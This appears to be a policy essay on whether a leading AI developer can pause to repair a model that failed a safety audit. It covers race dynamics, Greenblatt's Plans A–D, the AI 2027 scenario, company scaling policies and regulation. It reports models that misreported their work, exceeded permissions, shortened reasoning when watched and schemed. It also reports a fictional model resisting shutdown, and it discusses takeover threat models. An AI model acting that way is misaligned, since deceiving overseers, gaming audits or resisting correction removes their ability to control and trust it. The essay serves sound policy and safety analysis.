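The race models also bear on whether the leader should tell its rivals about the failure. If Armstrong and colleagues are right, news that the leader's usable lead has shrunk makes the race closer and so more dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests, however, that a visible pause gives rivals a chance to respond with restraint. A developer could try to get the benefit without the harm by announcing the pause and the fault but not how capable the model is or when it expects to finish the repair.

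None of these race models includes the possible benefit of giving rivals a detailed description of the fault. Rivals that train their models similarly could check for it, and if they found it, they would also have a repair to make. The leader would then lose less by waiting.

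## How much time a dangerous failure would need

The models that failed audits in 2025 and 2026 misreported their work and exceeded their permissions, often to finish a task. A more capable model could fail in a worse way by scheming, which means behaving well under observation while pursuing aims that its developers would stop if they knew about them. Repair times for ordinary faults are a poor guide to how long a developer would need to deal with scheming.

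Scheming makes it harder to predict how long the repair and the repeat audit will take. During the repair, the developer may rely on the same model, or a close relative of it, to write code and check results, and a scheming model could sabotage that work. It could also behave well in the repeat audit just to pass. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that current training already produces models that cheat and lie to get high scores. He led safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026 and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He says that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, and that no proposed fix is reliable yet. Reading a model's reasoning might not help much. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, reports that GPT-6 Astra wrote a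 much shorter chain of thought when testers told it that someone was reading it.

The developer would also need much stronger evidence of safety than for an ordinary fault. *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* suggests that a company might have to show a total risk of existential catastrophe below 0.25% over its whole lifetime. Testers can estimate how often a model falsifies data by counting cases over thousands of runs, but they can't estimate the risk of an AI takeover this way because the first takeover would already be a catastrophe. Writing for the AI Futures Project, Westover (2026) says in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. If he is right, a developer that insisted on such a case could use up any lead without finishing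 the audit.

### Ten years, three years or nine months

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts the possible responses by how much political will they need and how much time they provide. Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned.

| Plan | Time for safety work | Where the time comes from | What people do with it |
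| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | About 10 years | Strong international cooperation | Invest heavily in safety while AI advances slowly and under control |
| B | 1 to 3 years | The US government | Make a focused safety effort |
| C | 2 to 9 months | The leading company's own lead | Work on misalignment, then hand over to AI systems quickly |
| D | Almost none | A small team inside a company | Get safety research out of the models with little compute, and prepare a plausibly safe handover |

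Under Plans C and D, people hand over to AI systems, letting them do virtually all the work of building their successors and make the strategic decisions. Under Plan C, this handover might be "janky". Under Plan E, hardly anyone works on the problem, and the priority is to create more political will.

Greenblatt estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These figures are judgments, and other informed people make different ones. Christiano puts the risk at about 50% if developers build AI as fast as they can, which is close to Plan E. The gap between 7% and 75% also doesn't show how much an extra year would reduce the risk, because a world that agreed to wait ten years would presumably have more safety researchers and more careful companies as well.

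Today's leads would barely be long enough for Plan C. Most record-setting models since late 2024 led their rivals for at least two months, but none led for nine months. A leading company could therefore have little more time than Plan D provides, even if its managers wanted to wait. After weighing the probabilities and risks, Greenblatt still recommends focusing on improving Plans C and D.

Under Plan A, the extra time would come from an agreement that everyone can check, so no company would need a lead. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends this plan but doesn't predict that it will happen. The US and Chinese governments would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) from 2030 to 2040, and would prohibit rapid progress driven by automated AI research. They would also publish what happens in the data centres that train frontier models, and allow companies in several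 countries to reach similar capabilities, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

Whether Plan B would be enough depends mostly on how hard alignment is. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) replies for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years, even if AI speeds up the safety research. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. Both are forecasting how quickly an immature science will advance, and neither has much of a track record in doing so.

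### When to use a short lead

A company with only a few months also has to decide when to use them. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a plan for this situation by Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project. They assume that a responsible company is 1 to 12 months ahead and willing to slow down for several months.

They advise the company to keep making its models more capable at first. Once AI speeds up the labour of AI research about threefold, the company should take scheming seriously and put the models to work on safety under close control. It should stop scaling once its models can automate both AI research and safety research, whether or not they are aligned. It should then use most of its lead to align them before handing over to them, and keep some for afterwards, because the AI systems in charge will also need time to proceed safely.

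The reason for waiting is that more capable models can do more safety research per month. Suppose that AI does safety research a times as fast as people, but that people still have to do a share h of the work at their own speed. Then a pause of L months is worth:

months of human-speed research = L / (h + (1 − h)/a)

If people had to do none of the work (h = 0), a three-month pause would be worth 9 months of research at a threefold speed-up and 30 months at a tenfold one, which would be a very good reason to wait. If people have to do a quarter of the work, perhaps because they must check that the models aren't sabotaging it, the same pause is worth 6 months at threefold, 9.2 months at tenfold, and never more than 12 months, however fast the models become. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the plan depends on people needing to check only a small part of the research.

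Greenblatt and Larsen expect human understanding to become the bottleneck at about the capability level where they would stop scaling, which is one reason they would stop there. If it became the bottleneck much earlier, the company would gain little by scaling that far.

They would slow down earlier in some cases, such as when the lead is unusually large, and might also do so if control techniques were failing. But they would accept some extra risk of losing control early on to have more time later. They call misaligned takeover "arguably the most likely outcome" even if a company follows the plan, and expect real companies to do worse, by scaling too far and never deciding deliberately when to hand over.

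The main objection to this advice is that it encourages companies to race. A company has to race to be in the lead when the pause begins, and its rivals see only the racing. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, published an essay in September 2026 called "You can't do safety from second place" (listed in the podcast episode references in Shapira (2026), *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?*). thezvi argues that when Anthropic races to set a good example, it leads others to race as well as to copy its good practices. If he is right, the leader reaches the pause with rivals who are closer behind and less careful than they would otherwise have been.

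A promise to stop later is also hard to believe. Westover argues that a company that makes a real sacrifice to slow down now shows that it is serious, and gives governments more time to negotiate. He compares waiting for clear danger to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. The brakes may work less well than expected, even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is. Christiano also thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to stop when it matters most.

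This disagreement comes partly from different assumptions about who will act. A single company with a three-month lead can use those months only once, so it makes sense to save them for when they will help most. Westover wants the US government to slow all American companies at once, which would let each keep its lead over the others. But a company acting alone on Greenblatt and Larsen's advice has to recognise the right moment and then stop, even though its rivals are close behind and its own models are more useful than ever.

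### The decision in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, an earlier scenario by the AI Futures Project, follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that faces this choice. OpenBrain has automated most of its research and makes progress ten times as fast as it would without AI. Its newest model, Agent-4, is better than any human AI researcher. Agent-4 seems to comply with its instructions but is working against the company. The Chinese company DeepCent is only months behind, and China has stolen one of OpenBrain's earlier models.

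OpenBrain's staff find signs that Agent-4 is misaligned, and an oversight committee must decide whether to slow down. In the first of the scenario's two endings, OpenBrain continues because it fears that China will overtake it. The American and Chinese AI systems help both countries build huge arsenals and then negotiate a peace, which is really a bargain between the systems. The AI that results from this bargain eventually kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

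In the other ending, public pressure and worry about alignment lead the committee to slow down. OpenBrain restricts the memory that copies of Agent-4 share, so they can't easily coordinate, and brings in outside experts, who discover that the model was trying to align the next generation of AI with its own goals. OpenBrain shuts it down and builds replacements that are easier to understand, though perhaps less capable.

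This second ending requires that OpenBrain find the evidence before Agent-4 finishes its successor, that the restrictions work, and that the experts find out within a few months what Agent-4 was doing. The US government also gives OpenBrain the data centres of American companies that have fallen behind, which is help a real company couldn't count on. So even the hopeful version relies on something closer to Plan B than to Plan C.

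*AI 202X* quotes the scenario's writers as saying that the slowdown ending makes optimistic assumptions about alignment and that they don't endorse many of the actions in it. They later changed two of the ending's assumptions in AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), where OpenBrain has two strong rivals only one month behind and Agent-4 fights the company's attempt to shut it down.

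The first change leaves almost no time to investigate. The second means the company might have to contain the model before studying it, ideally without the model learning of the decision beforehand. That is difficult when the model does most of the company's research. The scenario does not show how likely either ending is, so it is more useful as a list of what a developer would need to have ready before finding such evidence.

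### When delay makes AI safer

Even a company that decides to wait might gain less time than it spends waiting. Lifland used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to compare some of the delays that Amodei had announced or proposed. For each delay, he estimated how much later AI would fully automate AI research and, after that, nearly all white-collar work.

| Delay | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
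| --- | --- | --- |
| Waiting 14 days before using each new model for AI research | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
| Waiting 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later |

By contrast, postponing one pre-training run by six weeks, as Anthropic did, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of the company's research continues. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate, and all these figures are medians of very wide distributions. The difference makes sense because making every new model wait slows the process by which AI improves AI much more than delaying a single training run does.

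Extra time doesn't improve safety if a company's researchers spend it on capabilities, and a company can increase safety research without any delay. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, calculates that moving compute from customers to safety research could cut the risk of catastrophe from an assumed 75% to 51% without slowing capabilities.

Critics of pausing doubt that safety research would advance much during a pause, because researchers may need the stronger model to learn anything important. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing like a general-purpose AI to experiment on. They worked mainly on theory, and the critics say little of it applies to modern systems. A pause that starts too early could waste years in the same way.

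This objection is stronger against stopping in 2019 than against stopping in 2026. Today's models already deceive their users and break out of test environments, so researchers have plenty to study. The repairs that Chen and colleagues tested on small models also worked on larger ones. But those repairs were for ordinary faults, and scheming might appear only in models more capable than any that exist now. Greenblatt and Larsen's plan partly avoids this problem, because the company stops after it has built a very capable model and can study that model during the pause. However, the company then has to keep a possibly hostile system under control.

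Computing power could also accumulate during a pause and cause a sudden jump in capability afterwards. If the world's stock of AI chips kept growing 3.3-fold a year, a developer that stopped training for a year could then use 3.3 times as much compute. By the earlier formula, its next model would gain 6.5 × ln(3.3), or about 7.8 points on Epoch's index, from the extra compute alone. That is more than half a normal year's progress in one step, and safety researchers would have no intermediate models to learn from. After a three-month pause, the jump would be only about 1.9 points.

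The jump is therefore a minor problem for a company using its own lead but a serious one for Plan A. The usual reply is that a long slowdown should limit chips and research as well as training. Plan A's designers also want progress to be reversible, so if the agreement broke down, the countries would destroy the computing power built since it began, for example with kill switches controlled by the other side.

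People can also waste the time they gain. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* points out that in the disasters Plan A's designers imagine, the monitoring works, but regulators defer to the companies and decision-makers approve safety cases because they want to believe in their own success. The same could happen inside one company near the end of its lead, when the people judging the repeat audit know that a rival is about to launch.

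Waiting could make the outcome worse if it lets a less careful rival take the lead. Westover thinks this danger from China is smaller than it looks, because much Chinese progress builds on American progress. If American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would have less to copy. Greenblatt and Larsen say that slowing down early would be "basically free" if China depended mainly on leaked American models and algorithms. But the argument applies poorly to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, since each can advance without copying the others.

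A responsible leader could also let a rival overtake it by stopping scaling, putting everything into safety research and offering the results to whichever company took the lead. Greenblatt and Larsen see some merit in this, partly because giving up the lead would show governments and competitors that the company means what it says about the danger. The rivals might not use the research, though Greenblatt and Larsen warn that this is convenient for a leading company to believe. They expect chief executives to reject the idea anyway, because most will push hard to stay ahead.

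## Promises and rules about waiting while rivals continue

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI planned to settle the details case by case, so it would have judged whether a rival was careful enough to qualify for help.

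More recently, the leading developers have made promises about their own models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each published a policy on how much safety work they will do before going ahead with a model, and each policy has a clause about rivals.

### Anthropic's clause about its own lead

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes waiting depend on the company's lead. In version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, the commitment to delay applies if Anthropic has built or is about to build a "highly capable" model and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". Anthropic will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment as long as needed to produce one, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

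Anthropic doesn't say how many months "soon" or "significant" means, and what the clause requires depends heavily on both. Rivals took more than three months to match seven of the eleven record-setting models from o1 to GPT-5.5 Pro, but more than six months to match only one, o3. A leader would therefore often have to wait if the threshold is three months, but almost never if it is six.

The clause also doesn't commit Anthropic to use its whole lead. Suppose the company is 12 weeks ahead and considers any lead above 8 weeks significant. It has then promised to wait 4 weeks, half the time the earlier example allowed for one round of repair and retesting.

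Few models would count as highly capable. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because AI has automated much of the research. A model that misreports its own work, as GPT-6.1 Astra did, would not trigger the clause unless it was also this capable.

That threshold may already be close. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier it had said, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The clause covers models that Anthropic will "imminently develop", so it might soon apply, but Anthropic would still need clear evidence that no rival was near. Such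 evidence is hard to find because OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for self-improvement that same month, although the two companies define their thresholds differently.

In another clause, Anthropic promises to match its competitors' safety, delaying its own models if necessary, when it has strong evidence that all competitors near its level can contain catastrophic risk. It also promises a serious effort to copy any rival's better safety measure that would cost it no more than it cost the rival, though it doesn't necessarily promise to delay its models to do so.

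None of these promises covers the case where a close rival has weak safety measures, which is probably the most likely case and the one that worries people most. Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider" pausing in cases it has not listed. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks pausing is appropriate.

Going ahead in that situation creates some obligations. If Anthropic considers industry-wide risk high and justifies its decision partly by the risk that other companies' models already pose, it must publish an analysis of how its models and safeguards compare with theirs. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report. This spreads responsibility for the decision, but only among people with a formal role in governing Anthropic.

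Anthropic's earlier promises also had exceptions. The original 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor heading for imminent catastrophe. GovAI notes that the second version widened this exception to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. In 2026, Anthropic changed its default from strong protections that it could lower if rivals were careless to weaker ones that it promises to raise if rivals are careful or far behind.

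### OpenAI's and Google's clauses

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to reduce the safeguards it requires in a capability area if another developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

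This clause doesn't mention a lead, so it would apply in the same way whether OpenAI was a year ahead or a month behind. It covers only the areas for which OpenAI has set capability thresholds, which in that version were biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra for deception and exceeding its authorisation therefore went beyond what the thresholds alone required.

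The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is vaguer about rivals. Google promises that once a model reaches a critical capability level, it will not make the model generally available until a company body has found the safety case adequate. But it describes some protections as recommendations to the whole industry, because they would achieve little if only one company adopted them. It says its own adoption of these may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

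| Developer | Situation | What the developer says it will do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | No rival will soon have a highly capable model | Delay until the risk is contained or the lead is no longer significant |
| Anthropic | All rivals near that level have strong safety measures | Match them, and delay if necessary |
| Anthropic | A close rival has weak safety measures | Consider a pause |
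| OpenAI | A rival has a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Possibly lower its own safeguards, but keep them stronger than the rival's |
| Google | Others don't adopt similar protections | Possibly not adopt some protections itself |

Only Anthropic's clauses can require a company to wait because of its rivals' position or conduct. OpenAI has the clearest lower limit because it must remain more careful than the rival, but that limit would be very low if the rival were careless enough.

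### Whether a conditional promise is worth much

The case for such conditions is that if one developer waits alone, it may only change who leads. In June 2026 Anthropic argued that a credible slowdown would need several well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and be able to check one another. It warned that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead", as Quartz reported. Such checks would be harder than counting missile silos, as arms-control inspectors do, because training runs are much easier to hide.

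GovAI also argues that retaining the promise to pause could have made Anthropic less honest. The company would have had to fall behind or use its escape clause, and using the clause would have given it a reason to claim that its model added little risk, even if that was false. GovAI concludes that openly admitting the constraint is better than retaining a promise the company won't follow in practice.

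One objection is that each developer judges its own lead and can always find it too small, even without being dishonest. Claude Fable 5.2's lead over GPT-6 Astra, for example, was either about six months or less than three, depending on the assumed speed of progress. A manager who wanted to release could choose the shorter estimate and defend it quite well.

Conditions about rivals' conduct have a similar weakness. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* describes an earlier Anthropic pledge to slow down if every rival did the same, and calls it "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will".

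Conditional restraint can work in Fudenberg and Koh's race model if each company sees soon enough what the other is doing. A company could make its condition for waiting easier to check by stating in advance how it measures its lead and how many months count as significant, and by letting an outsider apply the test.

Anthropic's promise to pause, though imperfect, may have had some value. GovAI points out that breaking it would have damaged the company's reputation, and keeping it would have credibly warned governments. A risk report that finds the danger unacceptable but still justifies a release is unlikely to get the same reaction. Eleven other companies have adopted policies like Anthropic's, and GovAI worries that they may weaken theirs without becoming more open in return.

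### The White House accord

If every developer had to wait after a failed audit, none would need a lead to wait safely. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

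The accord is voluntary and sets no limit on the speed of development. President Trump described it as "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. A company could therefore release a model the day after an auditor found it unsafe and face no legal penalty under the accord. The finding might still matter if the company's board acted on it, or if it became public and customers or investors reacted.

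### Assessors inside the companies

In November, OpenAI presented its programme of embedded assessors as a way of meeting the accord. These are outside experts who work within a company for a period instead of testing a finished model from a distance. In September, Altman had promised evaluators with "employee-like access", which was more than the accord required.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, according to thezvi. Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own monitors missed. Transluce, which studies how AI systems behave, has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire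 will analyse the models' internal computations, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers find and correct faults.

Critics say this is far less access than employees have. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can talk in any depth, which an employee worried about a rushed repeat audit might not want.

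Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also saw the programme as a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list.

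The assessments could improve the audits. METR can examine several checkpoints and choose its own priorities within the agreed run, which is much more than Apollo could do in its three days with GPT-6 Astra. But thezvi points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. They could find that a model is unsafe without being able to say whether the company had kept its promises about waiting.

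Apollo and Transluce also face restrictions on what they can publish. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which could include a model that failed an audit.

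METR worked under broadly similar terms at Anthropic. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. It also said publicly that these models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, so an assessor under such terms can contradict the company on an important point.

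Because METR works at both companies, it could in principle compare their unreleased models and judge which is ahead. That would solve part of the problem with Anthropic's clause. But METR's published assignment at OpenAI doesn't include such a comparison, and each company would have to trust METR not to pass its secrets to the other.

### A waiting period before models build their successors

Amodei argues that frontier companies need legislation as well as voluntary steps, and proposes five principles for it. Under these principles, as described in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, companies would have to assess risks, undergo tests and audits, and give outside evaluators employee-like access, in an arrangement similar to bank supervision. Regulators could block the release, training or internal use of a model if the risk was unacceptable.

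The other two principles concern speed. One would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help develop later frontier models, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. The other would let regulators stop companies from training or deploying models beyond certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power but proposes no values for the thresholds.

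Anthropic has imposed a 14-day wait on itself, during which a new model that advances the frontier may do safety and alignment work but not research on making models more capable. Amodei calls the company's voluntary measures experiments and says 14 days is much less than he wants the law to require. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic also decides what counts as safety research. Safety research can be hard to distinguish from capability research, because a better way to make a model follow instructions may also make it more useful.

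A waiting period could make repairs cheaper. A developer that withholds a faulty model from its researchers normally loses the help the model would have given them, but during a compulsory wait it would have had to do without that help anyway. If W is the waiting period, F the repair and A the repeat audit, then:

extra time without the model = F + A − W, or zero if W is longer

The eight-week (56-day) repair in the earlier example would add 42 days to a 14-day wait and none to a 60-day wait. The benefit disappears if the repaired model counts as a new one and the wait starts again, so a law would have to be clear about whether a repair restarts the wait. The wait also applies only to research, so a company that delays a public release for repair would still lose sales.

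The rule's effect on the lead depends on which developers it slows down. If it applied to every developer's new models, the gaps between companies should stay about the same. If it applied only to models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's own rule does, the leader would wait while a rival just behind could use its new model immediately. Rivals have sometimes matched a record-setting model within seven weeks, less than the proposed minimum wait, so a leader could lose first place partly because it obeyed the rule.

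### Capability thresholds

In a statement published a few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and Brockman ask developers to show sufficient safeguards before each new capability threshold and call for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. They argue that people might lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if it became far too capable for them to understand. Infocom, a Greek technology publication, reports that the statement leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do.

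OpenAI suggests that the requirements for the first threshold should focus on whether people can monitor a model, because it has found more capable models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, harder to monitor.

To locate the thresholds, OpenAI proposes perplexity together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the N actual tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then:

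perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. A lower number means better prediction. Perplexity doesn't saturate as quickly as a test with a fixed set of questions, because text always leaves some uncertainty to reduce.

Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies. One reason is that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose a model has a perplexity of 8 on a text of 100 tokens. If a second model gives the same text the same overall probability but divides it into 125 tokens, its perplexity is 8^(100/125), or about 5.3. The second model would look considerably better without predicting the text any better. A regulator could avoid this by measuring perplexity per character, but would still have to prevent companies from training on the test text.

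Perplexity also misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning, as Pachocki admits. This is a serious weakness now that so much progress comes from post-training. A company could stay within a perplexity limit and use reinforcement learning to build a much more dangerous model. OpenAI has published its models' perplexity over time, but it calculated the figures with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Amodei nevertheless welcomed the idea as a step towards a common measure of capability.

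### Laws that can already stop a release

The European Union's AI Act probably comes closest to giving a regulator the power to block a model after a failed audit. The European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model, and if it finds serious grounds for concern about risks across the EU, it can require the developer to reduce them. It can also order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's original timetable, these powers began in August 2026.

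But the Act doesn't require the Commission to approve each model before release, and the order would cover only the European market. A developer that failed its own audit could still sell the model in the United States. It might also contest the Commission's interpretation of the test results, and the dispute could last longer than its lead.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. Violations can cost up to $1 million each, but the law gives officials no power to hold back a model. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also relies mainly on published frameworks and incident reports.

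A law that makes companies follow their own frameworks can enforce only what the companies write in those frameworks. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for SB 53, while its promises about leads are in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which it calls voluntary. thezvi takes this as evidence that companies will write one document for the law and a separate, real one, and doubts that compulsory risk reports or audits will be effective unless someone can act on the results.

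China requires security assessments for many AI services before they open to the Chinese public, so its regulators can stop a launch. These assessments focus largely on political and other prohibited content, and a model could pass one and still be very good at hacking or deceiving its users.

### What competitors may agree on

Companies could agree on common limits without waiting for new laws, but antitrust law makes some of these agreements risky. The US Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to postpone new models for 60 days, customers would get better products later, and a court could see the delay as an illegal limit on output.

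A good motive might not make the agreement legal. In 1978 an engineering society argued before the US Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public, because price competition would lead to poor and dangerous work. The Court rejected this defence, holding that Congress had already decided in favour of competition and that an industry couldn't exempt itself because it thought competition unsafe.

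Agreements on how to test models or report incidents are much safer legally than agreements on release dates, because they leave each company free to decide when to release. US law also treats joint safety research more leniently. A company can wait on its own without an antitrust problem, and competitors can lobby together for a law that makes all of them wait. But a president's encouragement doesn't by itself exempt a private agreement from antitrust law, so the White House accord wouldn't protect companies that agreed on release dates.

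The Indian Express reported that Amodei has acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. He wants companies to work on voluntary standards now because legislation takes time. Antitrust law therefore leaves companies freer to agree on audits than on waiting, although a failed audit achieves little if no company waits.

### Foreign rivals and newcomers

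An American law wouldn't bind Chinese developers directly. Lifland estimates that the wait Amodei proposes would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by up to five months. If Chinese companies lost no time, that delay would fit within Amodei's estimate of the American lead, but it could use up the entire four-month gap on Epoch's index.

That is probably too pessimistic, since Chinese companies would have fewer American advances to copy. Amodei also wants tighter export controls on chips and limits on Chinese companies' remote access to data centres. But these measures make cooperation harder. The Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's first essay an attempt to hold back China through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI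 wins".

Smaller companies have their own reason to distrust such rules. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that rules written for developers with large legal teams let established companies shut out new competitors. He also criticises Amodei for worrying about how to align AI but not about how to align the officials who could shut it down, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

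Amodei would apply the law only to frontier companies, so most start-ups would be exempt. A newcomer would pay the full cost of audits and evaluators only when it approached the frontier, where it would already be spending far more on chips. The choice of who writes the thresholds seems more likely to entrench the leading companies. A leading company could argue for a limit just above its latest model, which would barely restrict it but would stop the next rival from overtaking it. An independent agency would be a better judge, provided it had enough experts who didn't hope to work for one of the companies later.

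Anthropic's lobbying gives critics some reason to doubt that it wants strict rules. According to Diario TI, Charlie Bullock of LawAI, which studies AI law, says the company lobbies for minimal oversight despite Amodei's essays. In October, a draft bill from Anthropic that would have overridden state laws became public. A month later, Amodei wrote that federal rules should mainly set a minimum and that states should be free to go further in most areas. He may have changed his mind, or the draft may have been a compromise meant to win votes in Congress.
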